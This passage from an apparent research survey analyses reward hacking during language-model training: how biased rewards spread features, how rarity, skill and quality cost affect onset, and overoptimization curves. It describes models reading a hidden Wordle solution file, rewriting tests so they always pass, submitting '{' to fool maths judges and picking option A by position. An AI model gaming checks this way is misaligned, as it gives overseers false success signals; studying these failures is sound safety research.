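The other term is the leakage from correctness to hacking, which can help or oppose hacks. Suppose rejected answers are hesitant, correct answers are fairly confident, and hacks are the most confident. Learning to replace rejected answers with correct ones then makes the policy more confident, which helps hacks even more. If hacks resembled the rejected answers, the same learning would work against them.

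The simplest example has one answer of each kind, and each answer has its own adjustable score. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so hacks gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted answers.

In this setting every hack is wrong by definition, so the odds ratio between hacking and correctness is zero. Learning to answer correctly can still promote hacks, because this leakage depends on how the parameters connect the groups. It differs from entanglement, which depends on how often two properties occur in the same answer.

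#### The bandit experiments

The researchers tested the formula on contextual bandits, in which a policy picks one answer to a prompt and receives one reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 rejected answers. Each answer had four numerical features, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random draws of them. The checker accepted two thirds of answers at the start.

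On one feature, correct answers averaged −1 and hacks averaged +1. Shifting the rejected answers' average on this feature changed the leakage but left the accepted answers unchanged.

| Starting hack share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct answers as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell throughout |
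| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

The table gives the starting values of the leakage and hack bias. In the second case, the leakage stayed near −1 during training while the hack bias increased, so the hacks' advantage grew. Correct answers still became more common at first because the policy replaced rejected answers faster than hacks replaced correct ones.

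The three cases that start with 30% hacks are the most informative because they differ only in their rejected answers. They have the same acceptance rate, correct answers and hacks, so an analysis of rewarded outputs alone would not show why their outcomes differ.

These are small models with fixed features and exact gradients. A language model's internal features change as it learns, so its leakage may change too. The paper's language-model experiment, in which hacks started in the majority and took over almost completely, fits with hack bias. Calculating the leakage in a real run would require knowing which accepted answers are hacks, and that cannot be determined from the training record alone.

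The CHERRL run without a planted bias could show part of this effect too if learning the task alone made self-praise rarer or "empower" more common.

### Changing the correlation directly

A better test of entanglement would keep the feature the same and change only its association with quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) came close to this in *Alignment Tampering*, using the word "AI" as the feature. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing "can you", about half of its answers were helpful and used "AI", and the rest were unhelpful or harmful and did not.

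The reward model in this experiment learned its bias toward the word "AI" from preference data, without an explicit bonus. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained the reward model on the best and worst of each four. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model gave answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84 and similar answers without it 5.23. We can read the difference of 0.61 as a learned α in the reward model's units.

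Best-of-16 with this reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 20% to 60%. Reinforcement learning raised it from 19.4% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues then built two more policies and repeated the process. In the weak-correlation policy, answers with "AI" were only slightly better than those without it, and best-of-16 raised the share of answers with "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. In the negligible-correlation policy, the two kinds were about equally good, and best-of-16 did not raise the share.

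The "weak" correlation was small but very consistent. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 22.56% of the preference pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.66%. So when just one answer contained "AI", it was the preferred one 97% of the time. Comparing the best of four answers with the worst makes a small advantage look more consistent than it would in random pairs. Even so, this is much stronger entanglement than the CHERRL odds ratios near 1 suggest, so the experiment doesn't show that a slight statistical association is enough to spread a feature.

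The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the researchers used different instructions to write the training answers for the two policies, and overall quality differed as well as the correlation. Like the sycophancy test, the comparison used best-of-N, so it shows how far the bias spread but not how quickly a policy would learn it.

#### A biased reward or a biased policy

Two further experiments separate the effect of the learned bonus from that of the entanglement. In one, Hahm and colleagues kept the original entangled policy and scored its answers with four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N selection still made "AI" more common. In terms of the earlier condition, α was negative, but Δ was large enough to make the sum positive.

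The other experiment used policies without the entanglement. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and checked that selection by an outside reward model did not make "AI" more common. They then trained both policies on reward models that had learned from the biased preferences. At the checkpoints with the best answers, the share of answers containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. The learned bonus seems to have been enough by itself to cause this increase, although the effect was much smaller than in the entangled policy.

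Amplification doesn't always require a correlation between bias and quality. The policies trained on ordinary conversations picked up the bias from someone else's reward model, and CHERRL's policies learned self-praise even though it was negatively associated with success. Hahm and colleagues conclude that the correlation is necessary, which is reasonable when the preferences come from the policy's own answers, because the reward model then learns its bias from the correlation.

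Very little entangled data may be needed to bias a reward model. When the researchers mixed entangled pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5% share was enough to amplify the bias about as much as the original data had.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A policy can learn to rely on an irrelevant feature because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because differences in the feature correlate with differences in true quality. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove either cause.

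To correct this, Moya and colleagues add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the feature, with the winner chosen at random. A tie has no effect if the policy already gives both answers the same implicit reward, so they select the ties with the largest reward gaps. In their experiments, this took fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on the feature by about the same amount. Ties can also help measure a bias, because a consistent difference in reward between equally good answers estimates α without the contribution from entanglement.

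## Feature cost: how hard the biased feature is to produce

On VerInstruct, self-praise took about four times as long to reach onset as the lexical feature, and entanglement seems too weak to explain the whole delay. The other candidate is the cost of producing the feature. Each of its three parts needs its own measure:

- *Rarity*: the baseline prevalence, p0.
- *Skill*: the success rate when a prompt asks for the feature outright.
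- *Sacrificed quality*: the drop in true reward when someone inserts the feature into an answer and changes nothing else.

A biased feature can be rare, difficult to produce or harmful to the answer without being all three. A small language model can write "Tuesday" whenever a prompt asks for it, but hardly ever does so in a story about an ancient forest, so the word is rare there but takes no skill. A strict layout may be difficult to get right even if it does the answer no harm. Writing only "{" in response to a maths problem also takes no skill, but it leaves the problem unanswered.

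### The price of rarity

Suppose a policy moves from showing a feature in a share p0 of its answers to showing it in all of them. The smallest move, measured in KL divergence, is to keep the starting answers that have the feature, drop the rest, and scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. This multiplies each remaining probability by 1/p0. The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability is then the same for every answer, which gives

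KL cost of certainty = −ln p0.

The feature cost is 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for a feature that starts at a probability of 1%, and 9.2 nats for one that starts at 0.01%. A KL penalty subtracts β times this amount from the reward. When β is 0.001, that is less than 0.01 units of reward in both cases.

Rarity affects best-of-N differently. If the bonus always outweighs differences in quality, the selected answer has the feature whenever at least one of the N samples does, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p0)^N.

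| Starting prevalence | KL cost (nats) | Selected, N = 16 | Selected, N = 256 | N for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 81% | nearly 100% | 7 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 15% | 92% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.6% | 23% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 6,932 |

Each tenfold drop in prevalence adds 2.3 nats to the KL cost but multiplies the number of samples needed by ten. The growth equations differ in the same way on the time a rare feature takes to reach 50% prevalence, which is roughly proportional to the KL cost under constant-rate growth and to 1/p0 under plain gradient ascent. We need experiments to find out which equation better describes real training.

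Average prevalence can also overstate how often best-of-n selects a feature. If a feature appears in 10% of answers to one prompt in ten and never elsewhere, its average prevalence is 1%, but best-of-256 would select it on about 10% of prompts, not the 92% the formula gives for that average. When Hahm and colleagues applied best-of-16 to the word "AI", its share rose from 20% to 60%, while the formula gives 97%. Uneven prevalence across prompts could explain the shortfall, and so could a learned bonus that was sometimes too small to outweigh differences in answer quality.

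### Six words in a forest story

In Prime Intellect's forest-story experiment, each run rewarded a different word, which allows a first comparison. The third column below converts each baseline to the count it would represent in a sample of 640 stories.

| Word | Baseline prevalence | Count in 640 | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
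| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | more than 100 |

According to the company's summary, each doubling of the baseline saves about three to five steps when the baseline is above 1%, and the relationship "flattens" below that. The table supports the first claim but contradicts the second. Each halving of the baseline adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean". The single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55. The number of steps stays flat only from "ocean" to "copper".

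The baselines of the rarest words are also very uncertain. All six baselines are multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of five batches of 128 stories, so "Tuesday" probably appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and three occurrences with 0.1% to 1.4%. These ranges overlap, so we can't be confident that the three words are in the right order.

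At the measured rates, most batches at the start of training lack the rewarded word in all three of these runs, and even "ocean" appears in only 45% of batches. The first "Tuesday" should still appear within five or six steps on average. That wait explains only a small part of the delay of more than 80 steps relative to "midnight", so most of the delay must come from slow growth in the word's frequency afterwards.

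We can compare the measured times with the growth equations. These runs had no list of rules to score, so the hidden word was probably the only part of the reward that varied. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the GRPO equation then gives

t50 = 2(√o − 1/√o) / η,

where o = (1 − p0)/p0 is the starting odds against the word. For a rare word, this wait grows with 1/√p0. The next table scales each equation to match the 11 steps for "forgotten".

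| Word | Measured | Constant-rate growth | GRPO equation | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | more than 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

Constant-rate growth fits "midnight" exactly but fails for the rarer words. Errors in the baselines can't explain this failure. "Tuesday" had almost reached 50% by step 100, and for constant-rate growth to take 100 steps, the word would have to start in fewer than one story in a billion. A word that rare would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 640. Plain gradient ascent predicts far too long a wait for every word. The GRPO equation comes closest overall, although the comparison depends on a single run for each word.

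Besides rarity, "Tuesday" and "copper" also differ in how much the rest of the story changes with them. Prime Intellect tracked other words too, and training on "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine of them by more than five percentage points. "Iron" gained 20 points and "seven" gained 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common, as the policy moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories. Training on "copper" had almost no such effect, because a copper key fits into nearly any forest story. The KL cost already includes these changes if the few stories that contained "Tuesday" before training were also adventure stories. Even so, a policy may learn more slowly when it has to change the plot to fit a word in.

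### Is any feature rare enough to be safe?

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks just take longer to learn, but even the rarest word in its table appeared in a sample of 640. Lyu and colleagues studied much rarer tricks, strings such as "{" or "Thought process:" that some judges accept in place of a solution to a maths problem. The untrained policy produced 19 of these in 174,760 answers, or 0.011% for all 14 types combined. In 300 steps of training against a vulnerable judge, it produced five in 76,800 answers and never began to exploit them.

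Lyu and colleagues then used fine-tuning to make the tricks more common. The tricks that reached onset had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers. At the natural rate, a step with 256 answers averages 0.028 tricks, so collecting even 234 would take more than 8,000 steps if the rate stayed the same. The rate would rise as rewards came in, but a run of 300 steps is still far too short, so rarity can protect a run of limited length.

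The same experiments varied rarity while keeping the feature fixed, which isn't possible with the forest words. The researchers fine-tuned three starting policies, and each trick appeared in 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. In the core runs, tricks reached onset in none of 112 cases at 0.3%, two of 112 at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%. The trend is in the expected direction, but with only nine onsets it falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.056).

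In the maths runs where tricks reached onset, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to the number of rewarded tricks per step at the start, so halving that number roughly doubled the wait. In the forest stories, halving a word's frequency multiplied the wait by about 1.5 on average across the table. The GRPO equation predicts a difference in this direction, because dividing by the standard deviation helps a rare feature most when nothing else in the reward varies. In the maths runs, the reward also varied because honest answers sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the division helped rare tricks less. Rarity should therefore protect a run better when the task still produces a mixture of good and bad scores.

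Even an exact baseline doesn't fully measure how close a policy is to exploiting a feature. Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't always bring an earlier onset, and Beigi and colleagues found a similar problem with hack rates measured during training. They scored each checkpoint by probing it on a fixed set of hacks. Checkpoints that hacked in under 5% of outputs but had high probe scores reached a hack rate of 37% after 20 more steps, while those already hacking in 15–30% of outputs but with low probe scores reached only 25%.

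### Skill

To measure skill, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B outright for each of CHERRL's features and had the bias judges check 300 answers per feature.

| Feature | Success when asked | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 100% | 116 | 91 |
| Tone | 98.67% | none | 68 |
| Self-praise | 95% | 478 | 460 |
| Format | 66% | 301 | none |

How often a model can produce a feature when asked doesn't reliably predict how soon it will start exploiting a bias toward that feature. Qwen3-4B can praise itself almost every time it is asked, but self-praise had the latest onset on both datasets. It can write blessing phrases even more reliably, yet it never exploited that bias on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because such phrases were rare in the starting policy's answers. If so, counting them in those answers should confirm it.

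The researchers instead attribute the ramp to the model's skill at producing the biased behaviour. In the 100 steps after onset, the rate of that behaviour rose by at least 40% in every hacked run except the one with the format bias. They conclude that Qwen3-4B needed many more steps to learn to write the strict three-part structure consistently.

This is plausible, but a success rate of 66% seems too high to explain such a slow ramp. If a third of attempts miss the bonus, the average bonus per attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.33, which should make the ramp about 1.5 times as long at most. But in log-odds, the format grew about 26 times more slowly during its ramp than the lexical feature did on HealthBench.

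The test may also not measure the relevant difficulty, because it gives the model a description of the format, while a policy in training has to find the format without one. The policy's unprompted three-part answers may satisfy the judge much less often than 66% of the time. The explanation also depends on one slow feature out of four and came from the same runs it explains. Varying the difficulty of a single feature would be a better test.

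#### Six levels of difficulty

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this for a hack in Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. They gave language models a simulated file system that contained the solution, and made the file progressively harder to find and read:

- *Level 0*: the prompt gives the file's location.
- *Level 1*: the file is in the home directory, and the model has to list the directory to see it.
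- *Levels 2 and 3*: the file is one or two directories further down.
- *Level 4*: the file system contains many more decoy files and directories.
- *Level 5*: the solution is also in encrypted form, with the key in a separate directory.

Each of five models played 30 games at each level, and the hack rate fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the solution in every game at level 0 and in none at the higher levels.

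These models can easily list a directory, so the drop between levels 0 and 1 probably reflects whether they looked for the file, not whether they could read it. They may also have treated the file's location in the prompt as permission to open it. Only level 5 adds a step that might be technically difficult.

The researchers prompted the models but did not train them, so the results show how difficulty affects the starting rate of a hack, not how quickly training would increase it. A model with zero hacks in 30 games could still have a true rate of up to about 10%, much higher than the starting rate of any forest word that took more than 11 steps to spread.

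Another of their experiments suggests that finding a hack can be mostly a one-off effort. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again.

### Sacrificed quality

If adding a feature lowers the true reward by *c* on average, the answer gains α − *c*, so the feature is worth adding only if α is larger than *c*. To measure *c*, researchers could add the feature to a sample of answers without changing anything else and have the clean judge score both versions of each answer.

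This cost differs from negative entanglement, which compares answers that have the feature with other answers that don't. The two groups may differ in many other ways. Entanglement matters early in training because the update reinforces whole answers that the policy happens to write. Once the policy can add the feature to any answer, the cost c better predicts what it gains.

CHERRL reports benchmark scores after training, which are only indirect evidence about c. A policy trained on HealthBench without a planted bias scored 47.4 on that benchmark, while those trained with the lexical, tone and self-praise biases scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. Self-praise had the largest loss and the latest onset, as we'd expect if it sacrificed the most quality. However, these scores also reflect whatever the policies failed to learn while exploiting the bias, so they probably overstate the cost of adding a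 sentence of self-praise to an otherwise unchanged answer.

The tricks in the maths runs replace the answer, so their feature cost is the reward an honest attempt would have earned. A trick increases the expected reward only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. One of these judges accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems. Writing "{" therefore roughly triples the chance of a reward on a hard problem but barely changes it on an easy one.

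The outcomes fit this account. Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with the added tricks, and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. In one further run, the judge accepted one trick 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26%, and the trick did not spread. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, though, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the difference.

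Therefore, the better a policy gets at the task, the more quality it loses by using a trick, as with the rewritten tests in Wu and Tang's experiments.

### How earlier training can make a hack cheap

Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers before reinforcement learning, and a few bad examples can make a hack much easier to produce. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both.

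The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A model can cheat by rewriting the test so it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being told to. During the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating appeared within 100 steps in the models that learned to cheat, and peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

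The cheats in the examples caused this change, not fine-tuning in general. Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other defence they tried.

The examples probably did more to make cheating less rare than to teach a skill, because a model that can write code for this game can also write a test that always returns "True". They also influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, a method that appeared among o4-mini's cheats. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target instead.

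Even after fine-tuning on the cheats, the models cheated in almost none of their answers before reinforcement learning began. A quick baseline check would therefore have found a cheating rate near zero for Qwen2.5-7B whether or not it had been fine-tuned on the cheats, although the two versions later behaved completely differently. Telling them apart might take thousands of samples or a direct inspection of the fine-tuning data.

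In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Cheating developed most slowly at 5% in all three small models. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80% of its answers at every percentage. After the original fine-tuning, the same model had stayed below 20%. That training included more cheats than the 100 in the 5% version, but also far more honest solutions, so the proportion of cheats seems to matter more than their number.

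Not every model responded in this way. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on o4-mini's cheats.

### A shortcut with almost no cost

If feature cost were the main influence on speed, policies should quickly and consistently exploit a shortcut that is common, easy and does not harm the answer. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied such a shortcut in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on a version in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

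Choosing A takes no skill and doesn't reduce quality during training, since A is always right. Choosing A also isn't rare, and a model that starts by doing so a quarter of the time needs a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats to do so always.

Many models learned the shortcut of choosing A. After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of test questions and answered about 26% correctly, compared with about 67% after training with shuffled options. When the habit appeared and how strong it finally became varied widely between models, and between runs of the same model with different random seeds. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept high accuracy and chose A much less often.

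Some of the variation between models may come from differences in how much reward the shortcut could add. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model solved the problem or just chose A, so the shortcut raised reward only on problems the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that solves 90% of the problems gains 0.1 in average reward from always choosing A, while one that solves half of them gains 0.5.

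This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B reached 82% accuracy with shuffled options and still learned to choose A 94% of the time. The shortcut may have had a larger advantage early in training than these final accuracies suggest. In the first stage of training, the models gave only a letter, with no room to work through the problem, so solving it honestly was probably less reliable when the habit could first form.

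The shortcut could also spread without changing how a model reasoned. In 66% of its test answers, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct solution in its reasoning and then selected the wrong option, according to an automated judge. The figure was 19% under a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning.

Neither feature cost nor potential gain explains the variation between seeds, because runs of the same model had the same questions, reward and starting ability. They differed only in chance events, such as which answers the model sampled. If a few early samples can change how soon a model learns a shortcut that is very easy to produce, measuring feature cost more precisely will not be enough to predict the exact onset step.

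## What happens to true quality as exploitation proceeds

A policy that exploits a bias in every answer may still write better answers than it did before training, or it may lose everything it had learned. An *overoptimization curve*, which plots true reward against the amount of optimization, typically rises while the policy learns the task, peaks, and then falls as the policy exploits the proxy's errors.

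### The formulas of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Researchers had often seen this pattern, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

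They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one formula for each method:

- best-of-N: change in true reward = d(a − b·d);
- reinforcement learning: change in true reward = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a reflects the early gains and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Under best-of-N, true quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For example, if the peak comes at N = 10, the gain is gone by about N = 740. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

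Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000. The other formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so optimising against them did less harm to true quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the proxy's failures mainly to unfamiliar answers, which become more common as the policy moves away from the answers in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not cause a downturn in true reward, because a higher proxy score would still always mean a higher expected true reward.

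A planted bias differs from the errors in a learned reward model. Its bonus is the same at any distance from the starting policy and never exceeds α. Once every answer has the feature, the policy can't exploit the bias any further, so the true reward should stop falling. Gao's formulas set no lower limit on the true reward. A single planted bias should also cause a single drop, whereas a learned reward model has many errors, and the drops they cause could add up to a smooth decline if the policy finds them at different times.

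### What later work found

Later work supports the general shape better than the exact formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two similar methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted them about equally well. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no downturn under one of the methods.

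Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible shapes for best-of-N: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They also state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but a planted bias can break this rule. Suppose true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a harmless feature in 1% of answers earns a bonus of 0.5. The selected answer's average true reward is then:

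| N | 1 | 30 | 350 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

With 30 samples, the winner is usually an excellent answer without the feature. With 350, the winner is usually the best of only three or four answers that have the feature. With 10,000, about a hundred answers have the feature, and the best of those is excellent too.

The same bias doesn't reduce the true quality of the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty. The bonus raises the probability of good and bad answers with the feature by the same factor, so the distribution of quality is the same as it would be without the bonus. This agrees with *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which shows more generally that the best policy under a KL penalty improves true quality if the proxy's error is independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning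 that huge overestimates are more common, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in quality. A planted bonus is never heavy-tailed because it can't exceed α.

More training data for the reward model also raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward. The limit grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. Their measured peaks followed this pattern closely, although a fit to log M itself was almost as good. They tested selection and reweighting of sampled answers rather than trained policies. More data of the same kind would not remove a bias in the labels.

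### A simple curve for one planted bias

For a trained policy with one harmful feature, we can write

change in true reward = honest gain − h × p,

where p is prevalence and h is the harm at full prevalence. Let the honest gain approach 0.2 as 0.2 × (1 − e^(−t/50)), so that the policy makes 63% of it in the first 50 steps. Let h be 0.3. Prevalence follows an S-curve that takes 44 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, with its midpoint at step 100 in an early run and step 300 in a late one.

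| Step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early run | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Late run | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The onset of exploitation determines when true quality peaks and how high. The early run peaks at 0.137 on step 67, before the policy has finished learning the task. The late run peaks at 0.198 on step 233, after making nearly all of the honest gain. Both runs finish 0.1 below their starting level, so the late run falls further from its peak. Testing the policies only at step 400 would show no difference between them, while at step 200 the late run would look healthy.

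How quickly the feature's prevalence rises determines how steeply true quality falls. If prevalence rises a quarter as fast, the fastest loss of quality drops from 0.0075 to 0.0019 per step. Peak quality hardly changes, provided the feature still reaches 1% prevalence at the same step. In the late run, the peak moves from 0.198 at step 233 to 0.196 at step 229.

The harm, h, determines how far true quality falls. With h = 0.1, both runs would finish with true quality 0.1 above its starting level. A policy ends up worse than it began only if the harm exceeds the honest gain.

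The step at which true reward peaks is a poor indicator of when exploitation happens. In the late run, true reward stays within 0.005 of its maximum from about step 170 to step 260, and noise could put the apparent peak anywhere in that range. The model assumes that the policy keeps learning the task while it exploits the bias. If exploitation interferes with learning, the early run would finish with lower true reward than the late one.

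### Steps, KL divergence and proxy reward

The same run can look quite different when the horizontal axis changes. Plotting against training steps shows when true quality falls, which matters most to someone deciding when to stop. But the effect of each step depends on the learning rate and batch size, so curves from different set-ups can't be compared directly.

Plotting against KL divergence removes some of that dependence. If a policy has finished learning the task but has not yet found a rare exploit, its KL divergence may barely change, so a delay of 200 steps could take up almost none of the axis. The spread of the feature then takes up more of it. For a feature that starts at 1% prevalence, reaching 10% takes a KL divergence of at least 0.14 nats, reaching 50% takes at least 1.6, and reaching 100% takes at least 4.6.

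KL divergence is a bad way to compare training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. Within reinforcement learning, a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping early.

The units can also differ between papers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. On Gao's axis, the policy would seem to have barely moved when accuracy collapsed. However, GRPO software often logs the average KL divergence per token, whereas Gao's figures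 cover whole answers. If the logged values here are per token, a 140-token answer would have a KL divergence of about 1.

Plotting true reward against proxy reward shows how much harm comes with each apparent gain, but not how fast it happens. In the simple model with α = 0.5, the spread of the feature after honest learning has finished raises the proxy by 0.2 and lowers the true reward by 0.3, so fast and slow ramps trace the same straight line, with a slope of −1.5. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on this kind of plot, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

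### Benchmark losses in CHERRL

IFBench scores for the policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench scores for the others, roughly measure the damage from each bias. Wang and colleagues tested the original Qwen3-4B too, which scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

| Benchmark | Planted bias | Onset step | Score | Compared with unbiased training | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
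| IFBench | None | – | 33.3 | – | +1.6 |
| IFBench | Lexical | 116 | 27.3 | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| IFBench | Format | 301 | 27.3 | −6.0 | −4.4 |
| IFBench | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | −9.6 | −8.0 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 | – | +4.6 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 43.2 | −4.2 | +0.4 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 44.4 | −3.0 | +1.6 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | −11.3 | −6.7 |

All six biased policies scored below the policy trained without a bias. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone policies still did slightly better than the original model, so they had lost most of the benefit of training. The other four did worse than the original model.

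On both datasets, self-praise was the last bias to take hold and did the most damage, so slow exploitation isn't necessarily mild. A plausible reason is that harm offsets part of a feature's bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, a feature with a harm of 0.3 spreads half as fast under constant-rate growth as an equally common one with a harm of 0.1, but does three times the damage once it is everywhere. A feature can also spread slowly because it is rare, in which case it may be harmless.

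The evidence for a general link between late onset and damage is weak. If the order of the scores were random, the bias with the latest onset would come last on both benchmarks one time in nine. Both cases involve self-praise, so they may reflect something specific to that feature. The other runs show no such link. The lexical and format policies tied on IFBench despite onsets 185 steps apart, and on HealthBench the tone bias had an earlier onset than the lexical one but did slightly more damage.

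Each score comes from a single training run, and the tests add noise. On a pass-or-fail test with 300 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 3.6-point gap between self-praise and the other two biases on IFBench could easily be chance, but the 11.3-point loss on HealthBench is less likely to be. The scores also depend on how long each run continued after its onset.

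### Curves that never turn

Sometimes the policy exploits a bias completely and the true reward never falls. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, every answer contained the word "AI" after reinforcement learning, and the policy also won more comparisons against its original version. The same happened with DPO and best-of-N. In the simple curve, h is negative in this case because answers with "AI" tend to replace worse answers without it.

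The bias is still real, since the policy could have given equally good answers without the word. It can also matter in ways a quality score doesn't measure. When Hahm and colleagues replaced the word with sexist claims, promotion of particular brands or signs of self-preservation, best-of-N selection made those more common too.

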